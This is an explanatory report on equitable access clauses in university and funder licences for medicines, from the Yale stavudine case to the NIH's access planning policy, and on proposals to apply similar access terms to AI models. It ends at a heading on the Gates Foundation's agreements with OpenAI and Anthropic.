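# Equitable access licensing by universities and funders as a model for sharing the benefits of AI

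## How access conditions entered university and funder licences

Equitable access licensing means licensing an invention on terms meant to make the resulting product available and affordable in poorer countries. Some institutions call it global access or socially responsible licensing. Universities and research funders developed it for medicines, and the idea took shape after a 2001 dispute over an HIV drug. The terms are written into private contracts, so they do not require a change in patent law. A university that owns a patent, or a foundation that pays for research, asks a company to accept them in return for the invention or the money. More recently, people concerned with who gains from artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed or agreed comparable terms for AI models.

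### From the laboratory to the price

The US federal government paid for 59 percent of academic research in 2001, according to *Addressing Global Health Inequities* (2005), a law review article by Kapczynski, Chaifetz and colleagues that made the case for universities to act. A scientist who finds a promising compound normally has to report it to the technology transfer office, the university department that patents staff inventions and licenses them to companies. If the office sees commercial potential, it will typically file patents in the US, Europe, Canada, Australia and Japan. Universities rarely have the means to run clinical trials, so the office then needs a company to develop the compound. The usual deal for a medicine is a worldwide exclusive licence, which allows only one company to use the invention. That company is often a start-up, which develops the compound for a while and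 then sublicenses it to a larger firm. The university receives royalties or shares, and it can revoke the licence if the company fails to develop the compound.

Years of trials follow. If the drug reaches the market, the company has no competitor while the patent lasts and can charge far more than the pills cost to make. The patent system is designed this way so that companies can recover what they spent on research, but the effect on poor patients can be severe. In 2000 the average world price of patented HIV treatment was over $10,000 per patient per year; by 2005 generic makers sold the same medicines for as little as $168.

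US universities own many patents largely because of the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which gave them the patents on inventions made with federal money. They had patented some inventions before the Act, but the number of US patents they received each year grew more than tenfold between 1970 and 2001. According to *One step forward, one step sideways*, an article on research into neglected diseases, universities own patents on 19.2 percent of the new drugs that US regulators approved with priority status. They also hold key patents on over a quarter of the HIV drugs approved since 1988.

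The Act left the government a power that could, on paper, do the work of an access clause. Under its "march-in" rights an agency can force the patent owner to license other producers, for example when health needs demand it. But the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US medical research agency, had by 2005 refused every request to use that power to make medicines more accessible. Two decades later, UAEM's *Tech Transfer on Trial Responsible Licensing Report* (2025) still described the same failure to enforce march-in rights. (UAEM is Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a student-led campaign group.)

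That leaves the licence as the place to set access conditions, because until the university signs, it owns something the company wants. After signing, it usually gives up control over how the company develops and markets the medicine, as Chokshi (2006) pointed out in *Improving Access to Medicines in Poor Countries*. Its position weakens further as the company patents doses and formulations and acquires exclusive rights over the trial data.

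How much leverage a university has even before signing is debatable. Kapczynski and colleagues concede that the industry may not need any single university, but argue that it needs universities as a group, so they should adopt the same terms together. They also argue that the terms cost little. Low- and middle-income countries (the World Bank's income groups below high income) supplied only five to seven percent of the US branded drug industry's profits.

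### The stavudine case

William Prusoff, a pharmacologist at Yale, helped discover in the 1980s that stavudine (d4T) worked against HIV. Yale patented this use in South Africa and elsewhere, and gave an exclusive licence to Bristol-Myers Squibb, which began selling the drug as Zerit in 1994. By 2001 Zerit was earning Yale about $40 million a year, almost all of it from rich countries, according to Salon's *Amy and Goliath* (2001).

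In 2000, about 1% of the 500,000 people in South Africa who needed HIV drugs were getting them. The medical charity Doctors Without Borders (MSF) wanted to run a pilot treatment programme in a township outside Cape Town. Stavudine alone cost over $1,600 per patient per year there. An Indian manufacturer offered a generic version for about 3% of that price, but the patent made it illegal for MSF to accept the offer.

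MSF first approached Bristol-Myers Squibb, writing to its South African division in December 2000, according to KFF Health News' *Advocates, Students Lobby Yale University to Allow South Africa to Import Stavudine*. On 14 February 2001, MSF asked Yale for a licence to import and use generic stavudine. Yale Daily News reported that the university's technology transfer office replied two weeks later, saying that Yale owned the patent but that under the exclusive licence only Bristol-Myers Squibb could respond to the request.

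Amy Kapczynski, then a first-year law student and later lead author of the 2005 article, had been to the world AIDS conference in Durban the previous summer and was working with MSF. She asked Yale for a copy of the licence, which it refused to release, and alerted the student newspaper. A petition by graduate students drew 600 signatures. On 9 March MSF wrote again, now arguing that the deal broke Yale's own licensing policy, which required licences to benefit society and to guard against a licensee's failure to market the invention. Prusoff then told the *New York Times* that he would strongly support the campaign.

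Days later, on 14 March, Bristol-Myers Squibb (2001) gave way and announced that it would sell stavudine across Africa for 15 cents a day, a price it described as below cost. Under an agreement with Yale, it would also make the South African patent available for free to treat AIDS.

Salon thought the timing suggested that the students had caused this, but a company spokesperson denied it. There were other pressures. The Indian firm Cipla had offered a three-drug combination in Africa for $600 a year in February, and Merck had cut its prices the week before. Bristol-Myers Squibb was also one of 39 companies suing the South African government over a law intended to let in cheaper medicines. The lawsuit was losing the industry public sympathy, and the companies dropped it in April. Bristol-Myers Squibb gave up few patent rights, since South Africa was the only country in sub-Saharan Africa where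 it had patent protection for stavudine. Yale reported no lost revenue. The industry was less afraid of losing African sales than of American patients asking for the same prices.

### How far the price fell

Accounts of the case put the price cut at 90, 95 or 96 percent, or at thirtyfold. They agree that the new price was $54 or $55 a year, but they compare it with different old prices. *Major Victory for HIV/AIDS Activists* (2001), a press release from the South African activist group Treatment Action Campaign, used the local price in late 2000. HIV Treatment Bulletin's *Bristol-Myers Squibb offers to sell AIDS drugs in Africa at below cost*, which reprints a *Wall Street Journal* report, gives two further comparisons. The percentages below are calculated from the prices.

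| Starting price | New price | Fall | Who gives the prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $1,600 a year, South Africa | About $55 a year | About 97% | Kapczynski and colleagues |
| Over $3 a day, South Africa, October 2000 | $0.15 a day | About 95% | Treatment Action Campaign |
| About $270 a year, discount price offered in Africa from mid-2000 | $54 a year | About 80% | HIV Treatment Bulletin |
| $3,589 a year, US and Europe | $54 a year | Over 98% | HIV Treatment Bulletin |

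The $1,600 and $270 prices can both be right, because only Rwanda, Ivory Coast, Uganda and Senegal had accepted the discount and South African buyers were presumably still paying the higher price. *The Silent Epidemic of Exclusive University Licensing Policies* (Chen, Gilliland and colleagues, 2010) reports a 96 percent reduction, which matches a fall from $1,600 to $55, as does the "30-fold" reduction in UAEM's founding story. The 90 percent in Think Global Health's *Student-Led Activism Transforming the Access to Medicines Movement* matches none of the rows. It may be loosely rounded, or it may come from an earlier cut. Bristol-Myers Squibb said it had lowered its prices in poor countries to 90 percent below rich-country levels in May 2000, well before anyone wrote to Yale.

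Chen and colleagues, who were UAEM members, credit generic competition for the fall in price. But the company cut its own price in March 2001, and Kapczynski and colleagues say generic stavudine did not go on sale in South Africa until 2003. The threat of generics probably helped to bring the price down, but by that account no generic was yet on sale there to undersell the brand. Sources also disagree about whether generics would have been cheaper at first. The *Wall Street Journal* put the company's new price $16 a year below Cipla's, whereas Kapczynski and colleagues say generic companies were still cheaper.

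A low price was also not enough to get the pills to patients. South Africa's government did not launch a national treatment programme until 2003. Generic stavudine was a main component of the programme, and in early 2005 the public sector was treating about 27,000 people.

### From one concession to standing principles

Yale had needed its licensee's consent, and next time the licensee might refuse. A week after the announcement, *With patent policy a balance to strike* (Yale Daily News, 2001) reported that students and staff were discussing that possibility and that the provost wanted a committee to review the policy. The campaigners proposed writing the permission into the licence from the start. They founded UAEM to press for this, in 2001 by some accounts and in 2002 according to UAEM's biography of Kapczynski.

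In January 2005 a working group that UAEM had convened at Yale issued a model "Equitable Access License". It would let generic makers supply low- and middle-income countries with the licensed invention and anything the licensee derived from it. The drafters adapted the idea from "copyleft" software licences, which require anyone who builds on free code to pass on the same freedom.

UAEM later set out principles and left the wording to each university. It released the Global Access Licensing Framework in December 2008 with five principles, and the second version, *Global Access Licensing Framework* (2010), has six. The framework covers every drug, vaccine and diagnostic, whatever the disease, and every country below the World Bank's high-income group, including China, India and Brazil. Generic competition is the default. A company's promise to sell at cost may supplement it but never replace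 it, partly because such promises are hard to measure and enforce. UAEM accepted that some products are too complex for others to copy. For vaccines and other biological products, it wanted companies to hand over materials and know-how as well, or to supply the product at cost where that proved impossible. It also rejected universities' common defence that they do not patent in poor countries, because the licensee can still block generics with its own later patents or its rights over trial data.

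The Equitable Technology Access Framework replaced this text in January 2021. UAEM (2021) widened the goal of affordable access from poorer countries to everywhere. It added "step-in" rights, which apply when the first strategy fails, and "reach-through" clauses, which extend the same protections to later uses of the technology. The framework also covers spin-off companies and development partnerships, which the older text, written around licences, did not.

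The texts that universities signed are milder. The *Nine Points to Consider in Licensing University Technology*, of March 2007, recommends that they "consider including provisions" for neglected patients and regions. More than 90 universities and associations had endorsed it by 2012, according to the Association of American Universities (AAU, 2012). In November 2009 Harvard, Yale, Brown, Boston University, the University of Pennsylvania and Oregon Health & Science University went further and, with the technology transfer managers' association, endorsed a *Statement of Principles and Strategies for the Equitable Dissemination of Medical Technologies*. Harvard Gazette's *Speeding new medicines and technologies to the developing world* (2009) presented the statement as a commitment to implement such strategies. Fourteen institutions, including the NIH, had signed it by February 2010, according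 to UBC News' *Rethinking drug development* (2010). UAEM's *University Access Dashboard*, which scores US universities, awards two points out of five for the *Nine Points*, three for the 2009 statement and four for UAEM's own frameworks. UAEM is not a neutral judge, but its ranking does match how specific each commitment is.

Signing a commitment to access did not ensure that a university's licences provided for it. Ramachandran (2022), in *Fulfilling the Promise of Global Access Licensing Principles to Enable Equitable Access*, recalls that Yale gave a Japanese company an exclusive licence on a similar HIV drug not long after the stavudine concession, and made commitments for low-income countries only after an outcry. Ramachandran sits on UAEM's North American board. UAEM has since put much of its effort into a more modest measure, the affordable access plan, in which a company sets out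 how it will supply poorer countries. The licence obliges the company to write the plan and submit it to the university. The measure began at the University of California, Los Angeles, and in July 2025 the NIH adopted a version for the patents it owns, according to UAEM's *Access*.

### Conditions in grants

A funder can set its terms even earlier, before there is an invention to patent. Under the Gates Foundation's Global Access requirement, grantees must share the knowledge from funded work promptly and make the products affordable to the people the foundation serves. The requirement also binds companies. The foundation, quoted by the Medicines Patent Pool (2024), explains that firms may sell at a profit in the developed world as long as the people who most need the products can get them. The Pool takes licences on medicines so that generic makers can produce them. CARB-X, which funds work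 on antibiotics, requires awardees to submit a "stewardship and access plan".

A project can combine a university licence with a funder's grant. The University of California, Berkeley, licensed a cheap way of producing the malaria drug artemisinin to the Institute for OneWorld Health without royalties, and the Gates Foundation supported the work with $42 million. A funder's control differs from a patent owner's, because a funder can withhold money while the project runs but, once it has paid, has only the rights reserved in the grant agreement.

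### What there is to share in AI

AI benefit-sharing means widening international access to the economic and social benefits of AI. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis distinguish three things that could be shared: the resources for developing AI, such as computing power, data and training; access to finished models, for instance at lower prices in poorer countries; and money, through corporate giving or an international fund. Which one looks best depends on the aim. A country that wants its own AI industry needs the resources, but sharing them could also spread dangerous capabilities. Money leaves recipients the most freedom, but they may remain dependent on foreign systems. Sharing may also be unnecessary if the market spreads AI on its own, and Clare and colleagues note that people in over 150 countries have downloaded open models.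 Access to models is the closest of the three to what a medicines licence provides.

Such access can mean holding a model's weights or using the model through an API. The difference resembles that between permission to manufacture stavudine and a low price on Bristol-Myers Squibb's own pills. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who holds them and has the hardware and skilled staff can run the model on their own machines, adapt it to a local language and keep using it if the developer goes out of business. The developer cannot take a copy back, whatever the licence says about its use. Open-weight models are those whose weights anyone may download, under a licence the developer sets. With API access, the model stays on the provider's computers, and customers send it requests over the internet, usually paying by the amount of text processed. They need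 very little equipment, but the provider can raise the price, change the model or cut them off.

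## How access clauses for medicines are written and what they have achieved

Universities and funders have mainly used four kinds of access clause for medicines. The mildest binds only the university, and the others place duties on the company that develops the product.

### Leaving patents unfiled or unenforced

A university can decide not to file patents in poorer countries, or promise not to enforce the ones it has there. Neither approach needs monitoring or gives the company much to object to. *Structural violence and the biomedical innovation system* urges technology transfer offices to reconsider filing in countries where a patent might block access.

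As UAEM objected, the company's own patents and its rights over trial data can still block generic makers. *Closing the access gap for health innovations* (Chaifetz, Chokshi and colleagues, 2007) points out that patents in exporting countries matter too. Many poor countries cannot make medicines themselves and instead import them from places such as India, so an Indian patent can cut off supply to a country where the medicine is not patented.

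### Opening the product to generic makers

The equitable access licence, which UAEM's working group issued in 2005, deals with the company's own rights. Chaifetz and colleagues describe three steps:

1. When the university grants the licence, the company grants back every right it holds or later acquires that could stop someone else from producing the end product. The university may use these rights only to pass them on.
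2. Anyone who wants to make or sell the product in a low- or middle-income country notifies the university and the company. The rights then pass to the notifier automatically, in return for a small royalty (about 5 percent of sales in middle-income countries and usually less in low-income ones).
3. If the notifier improves the product, for instance by making a version for children, it licenses the improvement back on the same terms. It can earn royalties on the improvement but cannot block others from using it.

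The main argument for this design is that generic makers have their own reasons to use it, so the university does not have to police prices, as it would if the company merely promised to sell at cost. But the licence transfers only rights, and a generic maker may also need materials such as cell lines to produce a biological medicine. Chaifetz and colleagues concede that the parties would have to negotiate over those materials.

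Chaifetz and colleagues give the example of emtricitabine, an HIV drug that Emory University discovered and Gilead sells. Emory sold its 20 percent royalty interest to Gilead and an investment firm, Royalty Pharma, for $525 million, with no access terms. They argue that Emory could have insisted on generic access and received the same sum, because patients who could not afford the drug added nothing to the royalties it was selling. That seems plausible, though they don't account for any value Gilead placed on controlling supply. Emory never used the clause, so the example doesn't show how it would work in practice. Gilead voluntarily licensed many of its medicines to generic makers. According to *Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention*, the company's own account, those makers supplied more than 20 million HIV and hepatitis B treatments in poorer countries in 2023.

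### Obliging the company to write a plan

Under an affordable access plan, the company chooses how to provide access. The Medicines Patent Pool and UCLA drafted the clause for these plans in 2020. In the version used at Berkeley, the company has three months from regulatory approval to submit either a plan or a written explanation of why a plan is unnecessary or infeasible. If the university still wants a plan after discussing the explanation, the company has three more months to write one.

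The plan must give strategies and timelines for affordable access in all low- and middle-income countries, and name those where the company does not intend to sell. Once a year the university may ask to review progress, and it may bring in an outside body with public health expertise. The company must consider suggested changes in good faith, but it does not have to accept them. The clause does not set a price or a specific penalty for a poor plan.

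This looseness is deliberate. Universities often license an invention before it has been tested in patients, when nobody knows whether it will become a product. The Medicines Patent Pool's *Upstream Access* warns that overly prescriptive terms at that stage may deter partners. According to UAEM's *NIH Access Planning Goes Into Effect* (2025), at least five US research universities have adopted access plans, and their licensing directors report no resistance from industry. The clause requires little, which may partly explain the lack of resistance.

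Cambridge Enterprise, which licenses the University of Cambridge's inventions, expects any objections to come later, from the company that eventually markets the drug. Its undated policy paper, which cites the World Bank's country groups for 2024–2025, reports that the Medicines Patent Pool knew of no completed plan. There was therefore still no evidence that the clause had got a medicine to anyone. This doesn't show that the clause has failed, because few plans can have fallen due so soon after 2020.

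### Giving the funder a right to have the product made

The Gates Foundation sometimes requires a humanitarian licence, which lets it have a product made and supplied for people in need whatever the grantee does. The Gates Foundation's *Humanitarian License Frequently Asked Questions* (2018) gives the standard text. The grantee gives the foundation a permanent licence that costs it nothing, applies in every country and leaves the grantee free to license others. The licence is also irrevocable and sublicensable. For the purpose of achieving Global Access, it lets the foundation make, use, sell and distribute two things:

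- **Funded Developments** are everything that results from the project, including products, processes, materials, software, data and intellectual property. Improvements to older technology count as well.
- **Essential Background Technology** is the part of the background technology (technology made before or outside the project but used in it) that the foundation would need. The grantee must own, control or have developed it, or have the right to sublicense it. It must also either form part of a Funded Development or be reasonably necessary for using one.

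Suppose a company uses a grant to develop a vaccine containing an ingredient it already owns. The vaccine is a Funded Development and the ingredient is Essential Background Technology. The foundation needs rights to both to have the vaccine made. If a third party owns the ingredient instead and does not allow sublicensing, the grantee must report the problem and will probably have to find a substitute or negotiate for the rights.

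The licence has to be sublicensable because the foundation needs a manufacturer to make the product. The Gates Foundation's *Global Access Statement* mentions the rights that "a sub-licensee" would need. The licence is also irrevocable, so the grantee cannot withdraw it after a change of strategy or a quarrel, when the foundation is most likely to want it. A manufacturer would hesitate to invest if the grantee could cancel its rights. The grantee must ensure that the licence survives any sale of the technology and, on request, promptly hand over the Funded Developments and Essential Background Technology. The duty to hand these over covers materials, which the equitable access licence leaves out.

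Grantees keep their patents, and they can ask the foundation to change or end the licence by showing that Global Access would work better without it.

### How strict a clause can be

Licensors can usually demand more when an invention is closer to market. The Medicines Patent Pool's *Response to Request for Information*, a joint submission on the NIH's draft access policy, recommends stricter terms for inventions that the licensor has taken into later clinical trials, or that are themselves products, such as a molecule. It cites an agreement on the antibiotic cefiderocol that limits the manufacturer's profit margin over an auditable cost.

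Gaulé and Conti (2008), in *Universities and access to medicines*, use an economic model to compare contracts. A university licenses a drug for a fixed fee *M*. Its payoff is *M* + *wq*, where *q* is the quantity sold in poorer countries (the "South") and *w* is how much the university values each unit sold there. The price in the South is *a* − *q*. The cost of making each unit turns out to be either low or high, with equal probability. The company learns the cost after signing, but the university never does. They compare three contracts:

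- **Exclusivity only in rich countries.** This is their simplified version of the equitable access licence. Generic competition brings the southern price down to cost, so the company earns nothing there.
- **Worldwide exclusivity with a price cap in the South.** If the cap is below cost, the company does not supply the South at all. The university therefore normally has to set the cap no lower than the high cost.
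- **The same cap, with a penalty.** If the company does not supply the South, it loses its exclusivity there and generic makers can step in. The university can then risk a lower cap.

Suppose *a* is $10, the cost is $2 or $4, and *w* is $7. The best simple cap is $4, and the best cap with the penalty is $2.50. With the penalty, the company supplies the South at $2.50 if its cost is $2, and generic makers supply it at $4 if the company's cost is $4. The university's payoff from the South is 49.1 with the penalty, 49 under the equitable access licence and 48 with the simple cap.

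In the model, the cap with a penalty is never worse than the other contracts, because a cap set at the low cost produces the same result as the equitable access licence. The cap is strictly better than that licence when *w* is less than *a* minus the low cost. The gain is in fees, however, and in the illustration average sales in the South are slightly higher under the equitable access licence (7 units against 6.75). The model also leaves out the cost of monitoring prices and enforcing the penalty, work that Chaifetz and colleagues wanted to spare universities. Gaulé and Conti note that the threat of generic competition is weak for products that are expensive to copy, such as vaccines.

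### What universities have done

Most studies of university licensing count policies and licences, not how many patients got a medicine. UAEM has assessed universities since 2013, and its current dashboard covers the 30 US universities that receive the most public money for biomedical research. It scores each university on eight questions, worth five points each, using public documents and a survey of technology transfer offices. Five of the questions rely entirely on the survey, so a university that does not reply can score at most 15 out of 40. UAEM chose this method to reward transparency, but a low score may reflect a failure to reply more than bad licences.

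Older British figures suggest that a published policy is a poor guide to practice. *Global health equity in United Kingdom university research* used a questionnaire and freedom of information requests to collect data on health licences from 2012–2013. Oxford and Aberdeen both reported access provisions for poorer countries in 81–100 percent of their licences, although only Oxford had a public policy. Edinburgh had a public policy but reported no such provisions. According to *Global health research and education at medical faculties in Germany*, 3 of 36 German institutions had an equitable licensing policy, and only one of the three reported using it between 2010 and 2014.

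COVID-19 gave universities a strong reason to do more to widen access to their technologies. For *Achieving equitable access to health technologies during a pandemic* (2025), Eni-Olotu, Hotchkin and colleagues sent annual freedom of information requests to 35 UK universities between 2019 and 2023 and searched their websites. They found that non-exclusive licensing of COVID-19 technologies rose temporarily at the height of the pandemic, but that there was no systemic change in policy and little or no use of international mechanisms for sharing intellectual property. The researchers belonged to UAEM, which publicised the study in *Lessons learned from UK universities' technology transfer practices & policies* (2025).

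The Canadian dispute concerns the lipid nanoparticles that carry the active ingredient in the Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine. In 2007, the University of British Columbia (UBC) became the first Canadian university to adopt global access principles, and researchers in and around UBC later developed the nanoparticles. Herder, Gold and Murthy (2022), in *University Technology Transfer Has Failed to Improve Access to Global Health Products*, argue that UBC's licensing did not live up to its principles. Stevens (2022) replied that 95 institutions, including UBC, had signed guidelines favouring non-exclusive, royalty-free licences for COVID-19 technologies, but this does not show what happened to the nanoparticle technology.

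UBC's principles affected some projects. Chen and colleagues report that the first licence under the principles covered a cheap oral form of the drug amphotericin B. *Implementation and impact of the global access principles*, a review of the first 15 years, gives two other examples, a portable vaccine cooler and a text-messaging system for patients with HIV, and discusses the obstacles researchers met.

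### The NIH policy

The NIH issued its access planning policy in January 2025, delayed it in March and reissued it in July. It took effect for licence applications on 1 October 2025. The policy covers drugs, biological products and medical devices based on patents that the US government wholly owns. Most of these patents come from the NIH's own laboratories. The policy does not cover inventions that universities make with NIH grants and own themselves.

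NIH (2025) requires the company to submit an access plan with its licence application, and will not grant the licence until it has approved the plan. This gives NIH more leverage than UCLA has after a drug is approved. If the company breaks the resulting terms and talks fail, NIH can narrow the licence, remove exclusivity, charge an extra royalty or terminate it.

The NIH policy requires less for poorer countries than for the US. A company's plan must address access for the US population, but it need only cover low- and lower-middle-income countries "as applicable". This requirement omits upper-middle-income countries. The company need only promote access on commercially reasonable terms, and the NIH can grant waivers in exceptional cases.

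Even so, the Bayh-Dole Coalition, which represents universities, investors and industry groups, argues that the policy weakens companies' incentives to develop inventions (Gulvady-Hayes, *Access Granted?*, 2026). It will take years to see whether the plans improve access, because a company does not have to give the NIH a publishable version of its plan until three months after its product is approved.

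### The Medicines Patent Pool

The most detailed estimates of health benefits come from the Medicines Patent Pool, which has negotiated licences for generic makers since 2010. In *Projected savings through public health voluntary licences of HIV drugs*, Juneja, Gupta and colleagues (2017), some of whom worked for the Pool, estimated savings of $2.3 billion by 2028, or $43 for every dollar spent on the Pool. They multiplied the number of patients in countries that gained access to generics by the difference between brand and generic prices.

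Morin, Moak and colleagues (2022), in *The economic and public health impact of intellectual property licensing of medicines*, modelled what would have happened without the Pool's licences. According to *TRIPS to Where?*, a review of such studies, they projected that licensing the HIV drug dolutegravir would avert about 152,000 deaths between 2017 and 2032 (range 35,000 to 313,000), and that licensing the hepatitis C drug daclatasvir would avert about 4,070 between 2015 and 2026.

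The review found only one study of actual outcomes. Simmons and colleagues examined hepatitis C licences, some granted through the Pool and some directly by a company, and found that the licences were associated with about 54 more people treated each year per 1,000 diagnosed.

The licences worked alongside other measures. Dolutegravir's maker licensed it to generic companies from 2014, but a price ceiling of about $75 a year came only in 2017, after the Gates Foundation and other organisations had worked with manufacturers. The US aid agency also committed to buying in advance, according to *Advancing global health access through market shaping*. In an economic model by CERDI (2026), a French research centre, lower royalty rates are another important source of gains from pooling.

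All these studies concern licences that companies granted, through the Pool or directly, on finished drugs already known to be valuable. They do not test university clauses, which companies accept years earlier.

### Six questions to ask of an access clause

The clauses differ most clearly in their answers to six questions.

| | Patents unfiled or unenforced | Equitable access licence | Affordable access plan | Gates humanitarian licence |
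|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | University | University, company, sublicensees and notifiers | Company | Grantee; the licence must survive a transfer |
| What is covered? | University's patents | Rights needed for the end product, but not materials | Licensed product | Project results and essential background technology |
| Who benefits? | Countries the university chooses | All low- and middle-income countries | The same countries; at Berkeley, also underserved US groups | People most in need in developing countries, or US schools and libraries |
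| At what price? | None set | Set by competition | "Affordable", undefined | "Affordable", undefined |
| For how long? | While the patents would last | While the blocking rights last | From approval, under the licence | Permanently |
| Who can enforce it? | Anyone relying on the promise, if its terms allow | Generic makers can use it by giving notice | University | Foundation, which can sublicense a manufacturer |

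The duties in an access clause have to pass to later licensees, because the company that signs the license is often not the one that sells the medicine.

The Medicines Patent Pool told the NIH in a submission that access clauses should cover the product, because the university's patent may be only a small part of it. If the first company fails, a replacement may have the patent but lack the manufacturing know-how, and patients then wait while it develops a new product.

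**Which countries benefit** can depend on when the list of eligible countries is set. A sample clause from AUTM (2012), the technology transfer managers' association, covers the 72 countries eligible for aid from the vaccine alliance Gavi on the date the licence takes effect, and the list stays fixed after that. Cambridge's clause follows the World Bank's income groups as they change, so a country that becomes richer can lose coverage. Companies may also leave out large markets. Gilead's hepatitis C licences initially covered 101 countries but excluded Brazil, China, Morocco and Thailand, according to *Pathways to ensure universal and affordable access to hepatitis C treatment*. Gilead added Thailand and three other countries after Malaysia authorised generics without the company's consent.

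A price commitment is easiest to check when the contract states a number. Gaulé and Conti cite a meningitis vaccine manufacturer that received funding and technology in return for agreeing to charge no more than US$0.50.

When an access clause takes effect matters as well as how long it lasts. A permanent right does little for patients until there is a product, and an access plan that is due after approval comes too late to influence the drug's design or trials.

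Often only the university or funder can enforce an access clause. Patients in poorer countries do not sign the contract and usually cannot sue under it. A university that earns royalties from the company may be reluctant to act on their behalf.

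## Proposals and agreements that apply access terms to AI

Several groups have proposed access terms for AI, and in 2026 the Gates Foundation made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Few of the proposals include contract wording. The agreements commit resources, but mostly to particular projects, and the published accounts give few of their terms.

### Proposals that borrow from medicines licensing

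The UN's World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) describes several access terms in *Commercialization pathways*, its guidance for companies that develop AI for health. One is field-of-use licensing, in which the owner divides the rights by territory or purpose and licenses each part separately. For example, a company could sell a diagnostic model itself in rich countries and license a local distributor in poorer ones. The licence could also require lower prices in low- and middle-income countries, allow royalty-free use in specified humanitarian situations, permit sublicensing for local production, or oblige the company to transfer technology. WIPO argues that such terms let a company serve public health and still earn money in richer markets.

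Some of the suggestions are specific to AI. A licence could let health services adapt a model to local diseases, and the company could share its training methods while keeping its data private. The company could also disclose how well the model performs for different population groups and help local experts audit it. An AI product combines algorithms, training data, software and a user interface, and the company can set different terms for each.

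WIPO also sees advantages in cloud delivery, which includes API access, because a company can charge poorer health systems less without revealing its model. But clinics then depend on an internet connection and on the company continuing the service, and patient data may leave the country. WIPO's remedies include versions that work offline, local data storage and clear commitments to keep the service running. Such a commitment would protect API users in roughly the way that an irrevocable humanitarian licence protects the Gates Foundation.

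WIPO lists these terms but does not draft a clause, and none of its three company case studies shows one in use. BenevolentAI and CytoReason, which use AI to look for drug targets, divide their rights by disease so that they can work with several drug companies at once. Qure.ai, an Indian company whose software checks chest X-rays for tuberculosis, reaches poorer countries on a large scale, and its tools serve about 15 million patients a year in over 90 countries. WIPO attributes this reach to regulatory approvals, partnerships with public health programmes and mixed funding, including an $8 million grant from the Gates Foundation. A company that designs its product for poorer countries from the start may need less contractual pressure to serve them.

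*Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, draws more directly on the history of medicines. It argues that patent pools and differentiated licensing helped medicines reach more people, and that similar arrangements could let developing countries use AI models, including proprietary ones, while still rewarding developers. Its recommendations, addressed to the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026, include patent pools for critical AI techniques, open licences with safeguards, and copyright exceptions for research and adaptation. It also recommends that the summit's final declaration commit signatories to open-weight models and culturally representative datasets.

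A patent pool would probably do less for AI than it did for HIV drugs. A generic manufacturer licensed to use a drug patent can often work out how to make the pills, but a license to use an AI technique does not provide the trained model. According to WIPO, BenevolentAI patents the methods that competitors could copy and keeps its model weights and curated data as trade secrets. A pool for AI would therefore need to include model weights, or promises of access to models, as well as patents.

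### Plans to share access by other means

Large buyers can demand access terms, as universities can through their patents and funders through their grants. The vaccine alliance Gavi does this when it negotiates bulk contracts. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" modelled partly on Gavi. This international public-private partnership would pool money from member states and development programmes, buy or develop AI systems, and distribute them at equitable prices.

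The group, which included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, saw three ways the market might fail poorer countries. Commercial systems may not suit local languages and values, companies may charge too much, and, to protect their secrets, they may restrict access so tightly that nobody can build socially useful applications on their models. More speculatively, the Collaborative could offer access to countries that joined agreements on AI safety. However, Ho and colleagues doubted that access alone would do much for places without infrastructure and trained people, and they worried about spreading dangerous capabilities.

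*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis et al., Centre for the Governance of AI, 2025) considers several ways to make access to AI cheaper. Developers could release open models or make their models cheaper to run. Governments could subsidise access abroad, as donors do with vaccines, or finance purchases. The US Export-Import Bank, for example, authorised nearly $8 million for foreign purchases of American AI between January 2020 and September 2023.

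Companies could also charge less in poorer countries. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month worldwide, or $240 a year, which was at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Netflix and Microsoft vary their prices by country because it is profitable, but Dennis and colleagues found no leading AI developer that did so at the time. They warned that customers in rich countries could disguise their location to get the lower price.

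Dennis and colleagues distinguish three reasons for sharing the benefits of AI: to speed up development in poorer countries, to give those countries more control over the technology they rely on, and to help governments win allies, customers or support for safety rules. Subsidised use of an American model could speed up a country's development and help the US government win support or customers there, while making the country more dependent on the US. As a first step, Dennis and colleagues suggest low-risk measures such as digital infrastructure and applications for development goals. The Gates Foundation is now funding similar work.

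In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) propose defining benefit-sharing as fair access to AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". They argue that AI's current course could exclude billions of people, and that the world lacks systematic ways to spread the technology fairly while managing its risks. Their framework combines redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer and training, and measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

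The "Central Claim" of *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) is that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technologies. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh compare the obstetric forceps with Volvo's three-point seat belt. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, kept the forceps secret for over a century, while mothers and babies elsewhere died. Volvo let other manufacturers use its seat belt design without paying royalties, and the design has saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the US alone. Volvo's choice resembles a university's decision not to enforce its patents.

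They give five arguments for the claim:

- People have human rights to essential goods, and technology is often the best feasible way to provide them.
- Advanced technology can do enormous good, and failing to share it squanders human potential.
- Nobody chooses where they are born, so birthplace should not decide who benefits.
- Inventions grow out of a "global tree of knowledge" that many people built together.
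- The rules of the world economy have helped to create the inequality into which new technologies arrive.

No single argument supports the whole claim. The human rights argument, for instance, loses its force once people's basic needs are met, and it leaves open whether companies or only states have the duty to act. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also concede that most ordinary uses of AI may not yet be necessary for securing human rights.

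The claim nonetheless sets a demanding standard for an access clause, because it covers everyone, whatever their country's income group, and requires that they actually benefit. A discount that people cannot use because they have no internet connection would not meet it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh leave the details of delivery to later work, but expect a mix of open models, access that is free at the point of use, state provision and coordinated global action.

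### The Gates Foundation's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

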